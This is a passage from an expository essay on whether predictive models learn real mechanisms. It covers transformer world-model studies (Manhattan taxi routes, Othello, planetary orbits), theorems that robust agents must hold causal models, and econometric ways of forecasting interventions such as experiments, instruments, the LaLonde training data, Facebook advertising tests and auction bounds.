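| Counterfactual simulation | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.57 |

When the language changed, the four predictors kept their order, although the three trained ones all got worse. When the type of task changed, the order roughly reversed, and the probe went from best to no better than guessing. Four predictors are too few to establish a correlation, but this contrast would be expected if they had partly learnt which problems a model judges badly. The competition problems were of the same kind in every language, so this knowledge would have remained useful until the type of task changed. Campos and colleagues found that much of the signal concerned the problem rather than the particular program. In a related test on Qwen3-Coder, a probe given only the problem, before the model had written any code, predicted whether the program would pass its tests about as well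 as one given the program (0.89 in both cases).

The two intervention-based predictors had mixed success. For Qwen3-Coder, the value probe and the ordinary probe both scored 0.76 in the familiar language, but in a new language the value probe fell to 0.73 and the ordinary probe to 0.67. For gpt-oss, neither intervention-based predictor was significantly ahead, and neither had an advantage for either model in predicting whether the program was correct. At some layers of gpt-oss, copying the located part of the activations produced the intended verdict more than 90% of the time, yet in a new language a value probe on that part did no better than one on a randomly chosen part. Activations can determine a model's verdict without containing information about whether the verdict is right.

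## Does a model that predicts almost perfectly learn how the system works?

The copies of BERT that failed on swapped sentences had scored only about 84% on ordinary ones, which left plenty of room for shortcuts. Researchers have also tested whether a model that is right more than 99% of the time can still rely on shortcuts, using systems whose workings they know completely, such as a street map, a board game and a planet's orbit.

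### Taxis in Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on taxi rides in Manhattan. Each ride listed the start, the destination and then every turn, such as "north" or "south-west". The models were trained to predict the next turn and were not given a map of the 4,580 intersections. The pick-up and drop-off points came from real taxi records, but the researchers generated the routes between them. One model was trained on shortest routes, another on shortest routes under randomly varied conditions, and a third on random walks through the streets.

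The models did extremely well on the usual tests. The turn they rated most likely was legal nearly 100% of the time. For new pairs of start and destination, 97% of the routes from the shortest-route model were the shortest.

Legal turns are weak evidence that a model has learned a map, though. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs. A model that picks columns at random has no information about the board, yet more than 99% of its moves are legal because the columns are rarely full.

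They therefore tested longer sequences. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, a model should allow the same continuations after both. On a scale where a perfect map scores 1, the shortest-route model scored 0.10 and the random-walk model 0.50. The researchers also reconstructed the map implied by the random-walk model's routes, using an algorithm that added a false street only when a route couldn't fit the real ones. The reconstructed map included flyovers and streets labelled north-west that ran east. When they instead added random errors to perfect routes, at the same rate as the model's errors, the map stayed much closer to the real one.

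Finally, they forced detours by sometimes replacing the turn the model chose with a random legal one. The table shows the share of rides that stayed on real streets and ended at the destination.

| Chance of a detour at each turn | Shortest-route model | Random-walk model |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

A detour is an intervention that puts the taxi where no shortest route would have taken it, so testing the model on held-out shortest routes couldn't have revealed the problem.

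### What was inside the random-walk model

The study concluded that the models were very far from recovering the street map. Two years later, *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) examined the random-walk model's internal activations and found an accurate map. For 99.6% of intersections, the researchers could tell from the activations, with at least 90% accuracy, when the taxi was there. The model also used this information. When they edited the activations to represent the taxi at a different intersection beside its destination, the model chose the right turn from the new location in 93% of 200 test cases, compared with none without the edit.

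They trace the illegal turns to interference. The model represents more than 4,500 intersections as directions in a space with far fewer dimensions, so the directions overlap. If the signal for the taxi's true position weakens, the signal for another intersection can become the strongest, and the model then picks a turn that is legal there. The signal weakens most when a taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its destination. Such situations make up 0.1% of the training distribution but 5.4% of the test used to produce the tangled map.

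When Beckmann and colleagues artificially strengthened the correct position signal, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. Under frequent adversarial detours, the share reaching the destination rose only from 63.1% to 71.9%, so a weak position signal is probably not the whole explanation. Their finding changes the diagnosis from a missing map to one that the model uses unreliably in unfamiliar situations. The distinction matters to an engineer repairing the model, but either fault would leave a passenger lost.

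The original conclusion holds up better for the model trained on shortest routes, where only 12.7% of intersections met the same standard. Beckmann and colleagues think the type of training data matters most. The comparison doesn't fully isolate data type, because the random-walk model was also larger than the shortest-route model and was trained on 91 million rides instead of 2.9 million. But the model trained on varied shortest routes was as large as the random-walk model, was trained on 31 million rides, and reached only 17.1%.

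Vafa and colleagues had seen a similar contrast in the board game Othello between two models that did about equally well on the usual tests. When the researchers forced unexpected moves on them, the model trained on artificially generated games still played almost perfectly, while the one trained on championship games failed immediately.

### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler could predict where a planet would be because he had found that planets move in ellipses. Isaac Newton's law of gravitation explained the ellipses and also applied to problems that Kepler's geometry couldn't address. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a transformer that predicts orbits has also learned Newton's law.

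They developed a test called the inductive bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to generalise in one way and not another when the data allow both. If a model has learned a mechanism, it should generalise from a few new examples in ways that fit the mechanism. The probe works like this:

1. The researcher describes the supposed mechanism as a rule $\phi$ that assigns every input $x$ to a state $\phi(x)$. In Othello, the input is a list of moves and the state is the resulting board.
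2. She makes up a small dataset $D$ in which the answer depends only on the state, for example by tossing a coin for each board and giving every list of moves that leads to it the same label.
3. She trains the model a little further on these examples and records its predictions $\hat{m}_D(x)$ for other inputs.
4. She starts again from the original model with new made-up answers. Vafa and colleagues did this with 100 datasets of 100 examples each.
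5. She compares the predictions for pairs of inputs $x$ and $x'$ across all the datasets.

Two probabilities summarise the comparison:

$$P\big(\hat{m}_D(x) = \hat{m}_D(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big), \qquad P\big(\hat{m}_D(x) \neq \hat{m}_D(x') \mid \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')\big).$$

The first score is high if the model treats inputs in the same state alike, and the second is high if it separates inputs in different states. A model that gave every input the same answer would get a perfect first score but fail on the second. The researchers rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

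In one test, a walker moves left or right along a line of five positions. "Right, right, left" leads to the same place as "right", so a model that keeps track of position should give both sequences the same label. Although a transformer and an LSTM, an older type of network, both predicted a legal next step every time, they generalised very differently. The transformer scored 0.48 and 0.68 on the probe, while the LSTM scored 0.78 and 0.92.

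The models trained on Othello tended to give the same answer for different boards that allowed the same next moves. Vafa and colleagues suggest that the models recover only enough of the board to work out which moves are legal. But treating these boards alike doesn't prove that the models lack the rest of the board. Beckmann and colleagues found that the random-walk taxi model also represents intersections with the same legal turns similarly, even though it can tell them apart. This similarity even helps, because when the model mistakes one intersection for another, the turn it chooses is often still legal.

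For the orbit experiment, the researchers simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions. Its $R^2$ on held-out systems was above 0.9999. Even 100 steps ahead, its mean squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that a planet stays where it was one step earlier.

They then tested whether the model could learn to predict gravitational force. After further training on the true forces at 1% of the points in our own solar system's orbits, it predicted the remaining forces poorly. In a larger test, they used symbolic regression, a computer search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law behind the model's force predictions. Newton's law is

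$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ is the distance between them. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, in which the distance doesn't appear at all. As a control, they gave a simple method the true masses, positions and velocities, and the search recovered Newton's law from its predictions in all five samples.

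Symbolic regression returns some formula for any set of numbers, so the formulas shouldn't be taken as laws that the transformer contains. A strange formula mainly shows that the predictions follow no simple law. The control also had an advantage, because the force depends on the planet's mass and the orbit doesn't identify that mass. A light planet follows practically the same path as a heavier one. But the missing information about mass can't explain the whole failure. In the solar-system test, the researchers rescaled the forces in each orbit, which removes the effect of mass, and the predictions were still poor. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose movements do carry information about the masses, and got another nonsensical formula.

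### Kepler or Newton?

In their reply, *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that the transformer failed partly because of three choices its designers made in setting it up.

The first was to divide each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treat each bin as a separate symbol, like a word. At the start of training, two neighbouring bins have no more in common than any other two. Even after training, the best linear readout of a planet's coordinates from these symbols had an $R^2$ of only 0.86, and a model without accurate positions can hardly compute distances. Using fewer bins helps, as does using the coordinates themselves as numbers.

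When the model predicts positions as numbers instead of bins, small errors build up as it feeds its own predictions back in, and the predicted planets end up crashing into the sun or flying away. Liu and colleagues prevented this by adding random noise to the earlier positions during training. With the noise level tuned, this version predicted better than the version with bins at every dataset size they tried.

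The remaining choice is the context length, the number of past positions the model can use. With a context of 100, the parameters of the ellipse could be read from the activations almost perfectly ($R^2$ about 0.998), but the gravitational force less accurately (about 0.9). With a context of 2, $R^2$ was about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse. Liu and colleagues call the first model Keplerian and the second Newtonian.

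Newton's laws explain why two positions can be enough. If $\mathbf{r}_t$ is the planet's position at step $t$, $\mathbf{a}_t$ its acceleration and $\Delta t$ the time between steps, then approximately

$$\mathbf{r}_{t+1} = 2\mathbf{r}_t - \mathbf{r}_{t-1} + \mathbf{a}_t\,(\Delta t)^2.$$

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last term adds the sun's pull. Two positions are too few to fit an ellipse, so a model limited to them has to compute the pull.

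The Keplerian model forecast more accurately. If each recorded position has an independent error of size $\sigma$, the straight-line part of the formula has an error of $\sqrt{2^2 + 1^2}\,\sigma$, or about $2.2\sigma$, and the error grows over later steps. An ellipse fitted to 100 positions averages out much of the noise. An analyst who chose between the two models by held-out accuracy would therefore choose the one that represents force less accurately.

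The choice would matter if, for example, a spacecraft fired its engine halfway through the record. An ellipse fitted to the whole record would mix two different orbits, while a model that used only the two latest positions could predict the new orbit soon after the engine stopped. Liu and colleagues speculate that the Newtonian model would have this kind of advantage in unfamiliar conditions, but they didn't test it.

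The study shows that design choices can determine which account of the same data a network learns, but it is weaker evidence that a network can discover physics unaided. The researchers chose a context of two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's laws. Their simulated stars also all had the same mass, so a planet's position alone determined its acceleration. In the 2025 experiment the stars' masses varied, so a model would need at least three positions to work out how strongly a star pulls. Being able to read the force from a model's activations doesn't establish that the model uses it, so Beckmann and colleagues also edited the activations.

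### When an agent must have a causal model

These experiments show that a model can predict well without the right mechanism. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, prove that this is impossible for an agent that does well enough under a large enough set of changes. An agent here is anything that makes a decision to achieve a high payoff $U$, so it could be a doctor or a program that classifies images. Its regret is the amount by which its average payoff falls short of the best possible:

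$$\delta = \mathbb{E}^{\pi^*}[U] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U],$$

where $\pi$ is the agent's policy and $\pi^*$ is the best policy given what the agent can observe.

The theorem makes these main assumptions:

- The agent's decision doesn't affect the parts of the environment that its payoff depends on. This is true of forecasting the weather but not of driving a car.
- At least some changes in the environment would change the best decision.
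- The agent has low regret under every local intervention, which changes a variable by a fixed rule that ignores the other variables, and under every random mixture of such interventions. This includes interventions on variables that the agent can't observe.
- The agent knows which intervention has occurred, but can't practise under the new conditions.

Under these assumptions, anyone who knows the agent's payoff function and its policy for each intervention can reconstruct the causal graph and the probabilities for all the variables that influence the payoff. This holds for almost all environments; the exceptions are finely balanced ones. If the agent is optimal, the reconstruction is exact. If its regret is small, the errors in the probabilities are at most proportional to the regret, and the reconstructed graph may lack weak causal links.

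The proof finds the points at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent bets on whether a hidden lamp is lit and wins 1 if it is right. Turning on a switch lights the lamp with an unknown probability $q$. We tell the agent that we will turn on the switch with probability $p$ and otherwise put the lamp out directly. The lamp is then lit with probability $pq$, so the best bet is "lit" if $pq$ is above one half. If the agent changes its bet at $p = 0.625$, then $q = 0.5/0.625 = 0.8$. A similar series of bets with the switch turned off gives the probability that the lamp is lit in that case, and comparing the two probabilities shows whether the switch affects the lamp.

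If the agent is allowed a regret of up to 0.05, it can choose either bet whenever their expected payoffs differ by no more than 0.05. The point at which it changes its bet then gives an estimate of $q$ between about 0.76 and 0.84. If the switch raised the chance of light only from 0.80 to 0.82, we might miss the effect.

The same idea applies one step at a time in a longer causal chain. The online post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* explains that, intuitively, the agent must take account of whatever directly affects its payoff, then whatever affects those things, and so on back through the graph.

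The theorem assumes low regret under many different interventions, so it doesn't apply to an agent known only to be accurate on a single distribution. If nobody touches the switch or the lamp, and the lamp is lit 70% of the time, an agent that always bets "lit" has no regret. Its success is compatible with any value of $q$, and with a switch that isn't connected to anything.

The result is discouraging for anyone who hopes that training on one distribution will produce a robust agent. To adapt well to interventions on both $X$ and $Y$, an agent would have to know which causes the other, and it generally can't learn this from observations alone, as with the storks and the babies. Richens and Everitt point out that, without further assumptions, no training method can reliably produce such an agent from those data.

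Later work removes some of the restrictions. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, extend the theorem to agents whose actions affect their environment, such as a robot in a factory. Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025), in *General agents need world models*, start from agents that can achieve many different multi-step goals instead of agents that cope with shifts. They prove that such an agent must have learned a predictive model of its environment, which can be extracted from its policy, and that better performance or more complex goals require a more accurate model. Another version of the paper, *General agents contain world models* (2025), concludes that building truly general AI requires world modelling. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses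 environments that involve chance and that the agent can't fully observe.

These theorems use "learned" and "contain" in a weak sense. The 2024 result shows that the agent's policy carries the same information as a causal model, but so would an enormous table listing the best bet for every mixture of interventions. The premise is also hard to check, because nobody could test an agent under every mixture of interventions on every variable. Richens and Everitt expect that the fewer shifts an agent is robust to, the less it has learned about causes.

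### Does richer data force out the shortcuts?

One reading of this work is that a model trained to predict must eventually learn the right mechanism if the data are rich enough. The best evidence for this is the random-walk taxi model, which learned an accurate map from lists of turns alone. The theorems describe what a robust agent must have learned, but they don't show that training will produce such an agent.

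On the other reading, training reinforces any shortcut that predicts well enough. The taxi model also supports this reading. The situations in which its position signal failed make up 0.1% of its training distribution, so getting all of them wrong would have lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. In the orbit study, the less mechanistic model even scored better in training, because tracing an ellipse gave better forecasts than computing the force. Training a long-context model on more orbits of the same kind would probably do little to change how it makes forecasts.

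The disagreement is partly about what "rich" means. Ten million solar systems make a large dataset, but in every one the planets simply orbit their star. Random walks through Manhattan include wrong turns and loops, so they cover many of the situations that a detour creates. They provide evidence about detours for much the same reason that experiments provide evidence about interventions. The second reading therefore seems right about what training favours, and the first is right about the special case in which every shortcut that matters causes errors on the training data.

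Beckmann and colleagues suggest training on more long rides that are still far from their destination. That would probably help, and it is easy when researchers can generate any ride they like. The seller who has only held sealed-bid auctions can't generate records of open ones this way, because she would first need to know how her bidders behave.

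## What evidence justifies trusting a model under an intervention?

Because a model can fit the observed data for the wrong reasons, Steinhardt proposes a stricter standard. He would call a parameter value good if it predicts well in many counterfactual settings, and not only on the distribution that produced the data. A mis-specified model has no true parameter, but it can have a good one in this sense. The standard constrains latent variables too. If some feature of a person's utility function would change what she does in at least one of these settings, the model has to get that feature right to predict her action there. (It wouldn't settle whether Bob, who would go on smoking in nearly any setting, values smoking.)

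Steinhardt concedes that it is unclear how to train a model to this standard, because analysts usually don't observe the counterfactual settings. Ilya Shpitser, who gave the example of siblings' eye colours, objected that he didn't see how counterfactuals get around mis-specification. In his view, analysts sometimes want to know a counterfactual, and mis-specification is then one of the obstacles to learning it. He seems right, since a line fitted to town speeds doesn't become more accurate at motorway speeds just because the analyst cares about them. The standard is still useful because it shows that she needs evidence about settings other than the one she has observed.

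### Experiments and the people in them

A randomised experiment deliberately creates the counterfactual setting by using a lottery to decide who gets the treatment. Before treatment, the treated and untreated groups differ only by chance, so the difference between their average outcomes afterwards estimates the effect. This requires no model of how people behave, but it does require that treating one person doesn't affect another. In a trial of job training, for example, trained workers might take jobs that untrained ones would otherwise have got. The comparison would then exaggerate the benefit, and training everybody would achieve less than the trial suggests.

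The result also applies only to people like those who took part. In the 1970s the National Supported Work programme gave up to a year of training to Americans with very poor job prospects, such as women on welfare, former prisoners and former drug addicts. Its evaluation, described in Imbens and Xu (2024), *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, covered about 6,600 people in ten cities and placed roughly half of them in a control group by lottery. Earnings rose substantially for women and for men who had been addicts, but hardly at all for young people. The effect also varied among the men. Training raised 1978 earnings by \$886 in a sample of 722 men, but by \$1,794 in a subset of 445 whose 1974 earnings were also recorded and who had been out of work more often.

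If the differences between people are on record, an analyst can carry the result over to a new population by reweighting. Let $\tau(x)$ be the average effect on people with characteristics $x$. Then

$$\text{effect in the new population} = \sum_x \tau(x)\,P_{\text{new}}(x).$$

Suppose training adds \$2,000 a year for the long-term unemployed and nothing for anyone else. If 75% of the people in a trial are long-term unemployed, the average gain is \$1,500, but the expected average gain in a city where the share is 25% is only \$500. This calculation fails if the effect also depends on something the trial didn't record, such as how many local firms are hiring. It also can't predict the effect on kinds of people the trial left out, because the trial has no results for them.

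### Instruments

Sometimes chance, or something close to it, has already pushed some people towards a treatment. Economists call such a push an instrument. Suppose people who live near a training centre attend more often than people who live far away (30% against 20%), and earn \$100 a year more on average. If distance affects earnings only through training, then the extra 10% who attend must account for the whole \$100, so training adds \$1,000 for each of them. With $Z = 1$ for people who live nearby, $W = 1$ for those who attend and $Y$ for earnings, the calculation is

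$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z=1] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z=0]}{\mathbb{E}[W \mid Z=1] - \mathbb{E}[W \mid Z=0]} = \frac{100}{0.10} = 1{,}000.$$

The analyst must assume that people near the centre would otherwise earn the same as people far from it, and that distance affects earnings only through training. But training centres are often in town, where there are more jobs. If living nearby is worth \$50 a year by itself, the true effect of training is \$500, half the estimate. Dividing by 0.10 turns an error of \$50 into one of \$500, so with a weak instrument even a small violation of these assumptions can cause a large error. A larger sample wouldn't reduce this error.

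The estimate also describes only the people whose attendance depends on the distance. It is a poor guide to compulsory training, which would include people who would never come voluntarily. The economists Angus Deaton, James Heckman and Sergio Urzua criticised their colleagues for relying too heavily on instruments and experiments. Guido Imbens replied in the *Journal of Economic Literature* that these methods had made empirical work more credible, partly because researchers now stated more clearly which population their estimates were relevant for. That gain doesn't help a planner whose policy would affect a different population.

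### Rule changes that have already happened

An analyst can also test a model by withholding the results of a past intervention and using the model to forecast them, as the economists did with the open timber auctions. Until 2014, the Wright Amendment restricted flights from Love Field, an airport in Dallas. In 2009, the economists Ciliberto and Tamer used a structural model to forecast which airlines would enter the airport's routes after a repeal. Canen and Song (2026), in *A Decomposition Approach to Counterfactual Analysis in Game-Theoretic Models*, made a simpler forecast. They used data from before the repeal to estimate how entry varied with a route's characteristics, including whether the law applied, and then forecast entry without the law. They report that this worked well for Southwest and United. This is encouraging, but they did the work after the repeal, so they could have known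 the outcome when they chose their method. The forecasts for San Francisco's railway show how much such choices can matter.

A model's success under one intervention is a reason to trust it under similar interventions, but only if rival models would have failed. For example, our auction seller couldn't learn from a trial of open bidding without a reserve whether her risk-neutral bidders had private or common values.

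Canen and Song also prove when a simple forecast of this kind is valid even though people respond strategically to each other. For a change in the reserve price, their main conditions are:

- Bidders know the reserve, and their private valuations aren't affected by it.
- Past reserves varied for reasons unrelated to the valuations or to hidden qualities of the items, once the analyst has taken the recorded characteristics into account.
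- The new reserves lie within the range of those already used.
- Each auction has only one equilibrium of the kind the analyst is considering, or bidders go on choosing among equilibria in the same way.

The analyst can then estimate the distribution of revenue at the new reserve from past auctions that used it, without working out any valuations. Marschak's point about the tax that changed often therefore also applies to bidders who react to one another. The second condition is the most likely to fail, because sellers may set higher reserves for items they can see are better.

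If some of the new reserves lie outside the old range, the forecast becomes an interval. Suppose past reserves were spread evenly between 0 and 0.4, and the seller plans to raise each by 0.1. Three quarters of the new reserves would still fall within the old range. If 40% of the auctions with those reserves would sell for more than 0.5, that is 30% of all auctions. Anywhere from none to all of the remaining quarter could also sell for more than 0.5, so the overall share is between 30% and 55%. The method can't forecast the effect of a move from sealed to open bidding, because that changes what bidders can do.

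### Can statistical adjustment replace an experiment?

Analysts often have no experiment, instrument or earlier rule change to rely on, so they compare people who had a treatment with similar people who didn't. In 1986 the economist Robert LaLonde tested this practice on data from the National Supported Work programme, which had trained men and women in an experiment. He kept the trainees but replaced the control groups with people from national surveys. He then checked whether the standard methods could recover the experimental estimates of the training's effect, which were \$886 for men and \$851 for women.

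Most of the survey-based estimates did not come close to the experimental result. They varied widely and were often large and negative, which would mean that training greatly reduced earnings, even though their standard errors were modest. The survey groups were very different from the trainees. Men in the training sample had earned about \$3,000 in 1975, compared with \$14,000 and \$19,000 for men in the two main survey groups. Tests of how well each equation fitted the data did little to identify the equations whose estimates were close to the experimental result.

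Better methods revived hopes for the practice in 1999, when Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba came close to the experimental result for the men with recorded 1974 earnings. They used the propensity score, the estimated probability that somebody with given characteristics is in the programme, to find comparable men in the surveys. Methods of this type estimate

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid W=1] - \mathbb{E}\big\{\mathbb{E}[Y \mid W=0, X] \,\big|\, W=1\big\},$$

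the trainees' average earnings minus the average earnings of untrained people with the same recorded characteristics $X$. The calculation needs overlap, which means that for every type of trainee there are some untrained people of the same type. To interpret the result as an effect, one also needs unconfoundedness: among people with the same $X$, joining the programme must be unrelated to what they would have earned without it.

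Imbens and Xu reanalysed the data with ten methods. A plain comparison of averages puts the effect at −\$8,497 with one survey and −\$15,204 with the other, against the experimental \$1,794. With the first survey, every adjusted estimate was positive and several were close to the experiment. With the second, they ranged from \$4 to \$2,420. When Imbens and Xu discarded people who had no counterpart in the other group, the methods agreed much better with each other. With the first survey they also agreed with the experiment, but with the second they were all negative, while the experimental effect for the remaining trainees was \$306. (The samples were by then too small for this last difference to be statistically significant.)

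Agreement between methods therefore shows that they are estimating the same comparison, but not that the comparison is causal. Some of the newer methods are "doubly robust", meaning that with enough data they give the right answer if either the model of earnings or the model of who joins is correct. Shpitser recommended such methods to Steinhardt, but they still assume unconfoundedness.

A placebo test can reveal problems by estimating an effect that should be zero. Training that began after 1975 can't have affected earnings in 1975, yet with both surveys, every method found a large negative effect on those earnings. This removes the main reason for trusting the main estimates, though it doesn't prove them wrong, since the test has to leave out 1975 earnings as a control, and controlling for them may be what makes the groups comparable. Even the successful average concealed errors for trainees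 with different characteristics. The experiment implied effects between −\$236 and \$3,817 for them, while the first survey gave effects from −\$5,667 to \$7,102 before Imbens and Xu removed the poorly matched people.

They also describe a more favourable case, a study of how the size of a lottery prize affected winners' later earnings. The study had earnings data for six earlier years for each player and passed the placebo tests.

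### Adverts at Facebook

LaLonde's survey groups lived in different places and had answered different questions, so richer data might solve the problem. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) tested this in *Close Enough?*, using 663 advertising experiments at Facebook and more than 5,000 facts about each user. In each experiment, a randomly chosen control group couldn't see the advert. The researchers ignored this group and compared users who saw the advert with users who were eligible but happened not to see it.

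The study used two methods. Propensity score matching groups users by their predicted chance of seeing the advert and compares purchases within each group. Double machine learning predicts both who sees the advert and who buys, then relates the unexplained part of one to the unexplained part of the other. The table shows the median lift, where lift is the percentage increase the advert caused in each outcome.

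| Outcome | Experiment | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as filling a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

For purchases, the better method overestimated the median effect almost fivefold. Gordon, Zettelmeyer and Bhargava (2023), in *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement*, found similar errors in a smaller set of 15 experiments. In half of the experiments, every method's estimate of the increase in purchases was off by a factor of three.

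The cause is how Facebook chooses who sees an advert. It awards each showing through an auction that takes account of how likely the user is to respond at that moment, and it doesn't keep most of the details. Suppose a group of users look identical in the stored data, but half of them are shopping for shoes this week. Without the advert, 2% of the shoppers and 0.5% of the others would buy a pair. The advert raises everyone's chance of buying by a tenth. If Facebook shows it to 80% of the shoppers and 20% of the others, then 1.87% of the users who see it buy shoes, compared with 0.8% of those who don't. The apparent lift is 134%, although the true lift is 10%, and adding more users would not correct the error.

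Gordon and colleagues therefore call this more of a "data problem" than a "model problem". Both methods did better in campaigns aimed at a broad audience than in campaigns aimed at people who had already dealt with the advertiser. The experiments come from advertisers who chose to run them, so the size of the error may differ for other advertisers.

### Relations that stay the same

Data from several environments can also provide evidence. A relation that holds in all of them may also hold in the next. In the shed example, $X_1$ is the outdoor temperature, $Y$ is the shed temperature and $X_2$ is the thermometer reading. Suppose the weather is more variable at a second shed and its walls are draughtier, so that the variance of $X_1$ and the variance of the noise in $Y$ are both 4 instead of 1.

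| Shed | Best weights on $X_1$ and $X_2$ together | Slope of $Y$ on $X_1$ alone |
|---|---|---|
| Both variances 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 |
| Both variances 4 | 0.2 and 0.8 | 1 |

The weather now predicts less accurately, so the thermometer gets more weight. Only the slope from the regression on $X_1$ alone stays the same, and this slope is also the effect of the weather on the shed.

In 2016 Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen turned this idea into a method called invariant causal prediction. It tries every subset of the predictors and keeps those for which both the fitted equation and the spread of its errors are the same in all environments. It then identifies as causes only the predictors that appear in every subset it kept. Suppose only the weather's variance differs between the sheds. The subset with $X_1$ alone passes, and so does the subset with $X_1$ and $X_2$, because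 its best weights are still one half each. Both subsets contain $X_1$, so the method correctly identifies only $X_1$ as a cause.

The method assumes that nothing has interfered with the outcome's mechanism. The draughts in the table violate this assumption because they raise the error variance around the $X_1$ line from 1 to 4. No subset passes, so the method identifies no causes. This failure is safe, but it leaves the analyst without a model.

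Invariant risk minimisation, which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced along with the original of the shed example, asks for less. It requires only that one set of coefficients be the best in every environment, and it allows the size of the errors to differ. In its practical version, the computer minimises

$$\sum_e \big[R_e(f) + \lambda\,D_e(f)^2\big],$$

where $R_e(f)$ is the forecast's mean squared error in environment $e$, $D_e(f)$ is the rate at which that error would change if one scaled all the forecasts up slightly, and $\lambda$ sets the importance of the penalty. For the forecast $aX_1 + bX_2$, with both variances equal to $\sigma^2$,

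$$D_e = 2\sigma^2\big[(a+b)(a+b-1) + b(b-1)\big] + 2b^2.$$

This can be zero for both $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $\sigma^2 = 4$ only if $b = 0$ and $a$ is either 0 or 1. Of these, $a = 1$ has the smaller error, so with a large enough $\lambda$ the method finds the right rule from just two sheds.

Testing for invariance doesn't always work so well. Suppose each shed also has two electronic gauges. In the first shed, one gauge moves by 0.9 for every degree of real change and the other by 0.6, and in the second shed the two are swapped. Neither gauge has a stable relation to the temperature, but their sum moves by 1.5 per degree in both sheds. If the temperature varies equally in both sheds, the sum passes any test of invariance, and if the gauges are precise, it predicts the temperature better than the weather does. But the sum is useless in a third shed where both gauges are stuck.

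Elan Rosenfeld, Pradeep Ravikumar and Andrej Risteski proved in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) that this problem is general. In their linear setting, the method is guaranteed to find the right rule only if there are more environments than spurious features. Otherwise, a rule that uses those features can satisfy the method's requirement and have a lower training error than the right rule. For non-linear models, they showed that a rule can look almost perfectly invariant in training and still rely on spurious features wherever the new data differ enough from the old. A photograph has thousands of features and most datasets come from a handful of sources, which may be one reason the method did no better than plain training in the image comparisons.

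### Ranges instead of single forecasts

When the evidence can't single out a model, an analyst can report the range of forecasts consistent with it. The economists Philip Haile and Elie Tamer did this for open auctions in 2003. The standard theory treats a losing bidder's last bid as her valuation, but real bidders sometimes raise the price by more than they need to, or stay silent while it is still below their valuation. Haile and Tamer assumed only that nobody bids more than the item is worth to her, and that nobody lets a rival win at a price she would be willing to beat. If a bidder's last offer for a house was \$300,000, and it sold to a rival for \$340,000 with a minimum raise of \$5,000, her valuation lies between \$300,000 and \$345,000.

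Sealed bids are harder to interpret because they depend on what each bidder knows about her rivals. Our seller's risk-neutral bidder offers 0.4 because her valuation is 0.8 and she knows only the general spread of bids. If she knew that her rival would bid just under 0.4, she might make the same offer with a valuation of 0.5 or 0.9. Tamer, Ziani and Syrgkanis (2018), in *Inference on Auctions with Weak Assumptions on Information*, therefore look for every valuation that could explain the bids under at least one state of knowledge, which may differ between auctions. They assume only that no other bid would have earned a bidder more on average, given what she knew. A computer can check this condition quickly and find the lowest and highest revenue that a new rule might bring.

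Grundl and Zhu (2019), in *Robust Inference in First-Price Auctions*, start instead from the high bids seen in laboratory auctions, without assuming a reason for them. If people bid at least what risk-neutral theory predicts, but no more than their valuations, each valuation must lie between the bid and the figure the risk-neutral formula gives for that bid. For the Houston business students, the lower limit always held, but the upper limit held less often. The share of bids above the best risk-neutral reply was about 92% against two rivals but only 72% against five. Grundl and Zhu found that their bounds on the distribution of valuations still held in these data.

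In *Robust Multi-agent Counterfactual Prediction*, Peysakhovich, Kroer and Lerer relax the assumption that people choose the best action. The analyst picks an amount $\varepsilon$ and assumes that nobody could gain more than $\varepsilon$ by acting differently, under the old rules or the new ones. The method then searches for the lowest and highest revenue consistent with the records. An exact solution is practical only in small cases, so they use an approximation in which simulated players repeatedly respond to each other's past choices. When they applied the method to auctions and school choice, some forecasts were much more sensitive to $\varepsilon$ than others.

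Even a small $\varepsilon$ can greatly widen the range of valuations consistent with a bid. When a rival's bids are uniform on $[0, 0.5]$, a risk-neutral bidder with valuation $v$ who bids $b$ gives up $(v-2b)^2/2$ compared with her best bid. If she bids 0.4, her valuation must be exactly 0.8 when $\varepsilon = 0$. If she might be giving up as much as $\varepsilon = 0.01$, it could be anything from 0.66 to 0.94, and a standard error wouldn't reflect this uncertainty.

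For our seller, who is considering open bidding with a reserve of 0.5, the range of possible revenues depends on what she is willing to assume. Grundl and Zhu's condition puts each valuation between $b$ and $2b$. At the lower end nobody would pay more than 0.5, so her revenue could be anything from 0 to 0.417, compared with 0.333 today. If she also knows that her bidders have private values and are no more risk-averse than the square-root utility implies, the range narrows to between 0.287 and 0.417, which still includes 0.333, so she can't tell whether the change would raise or lower her revenue.

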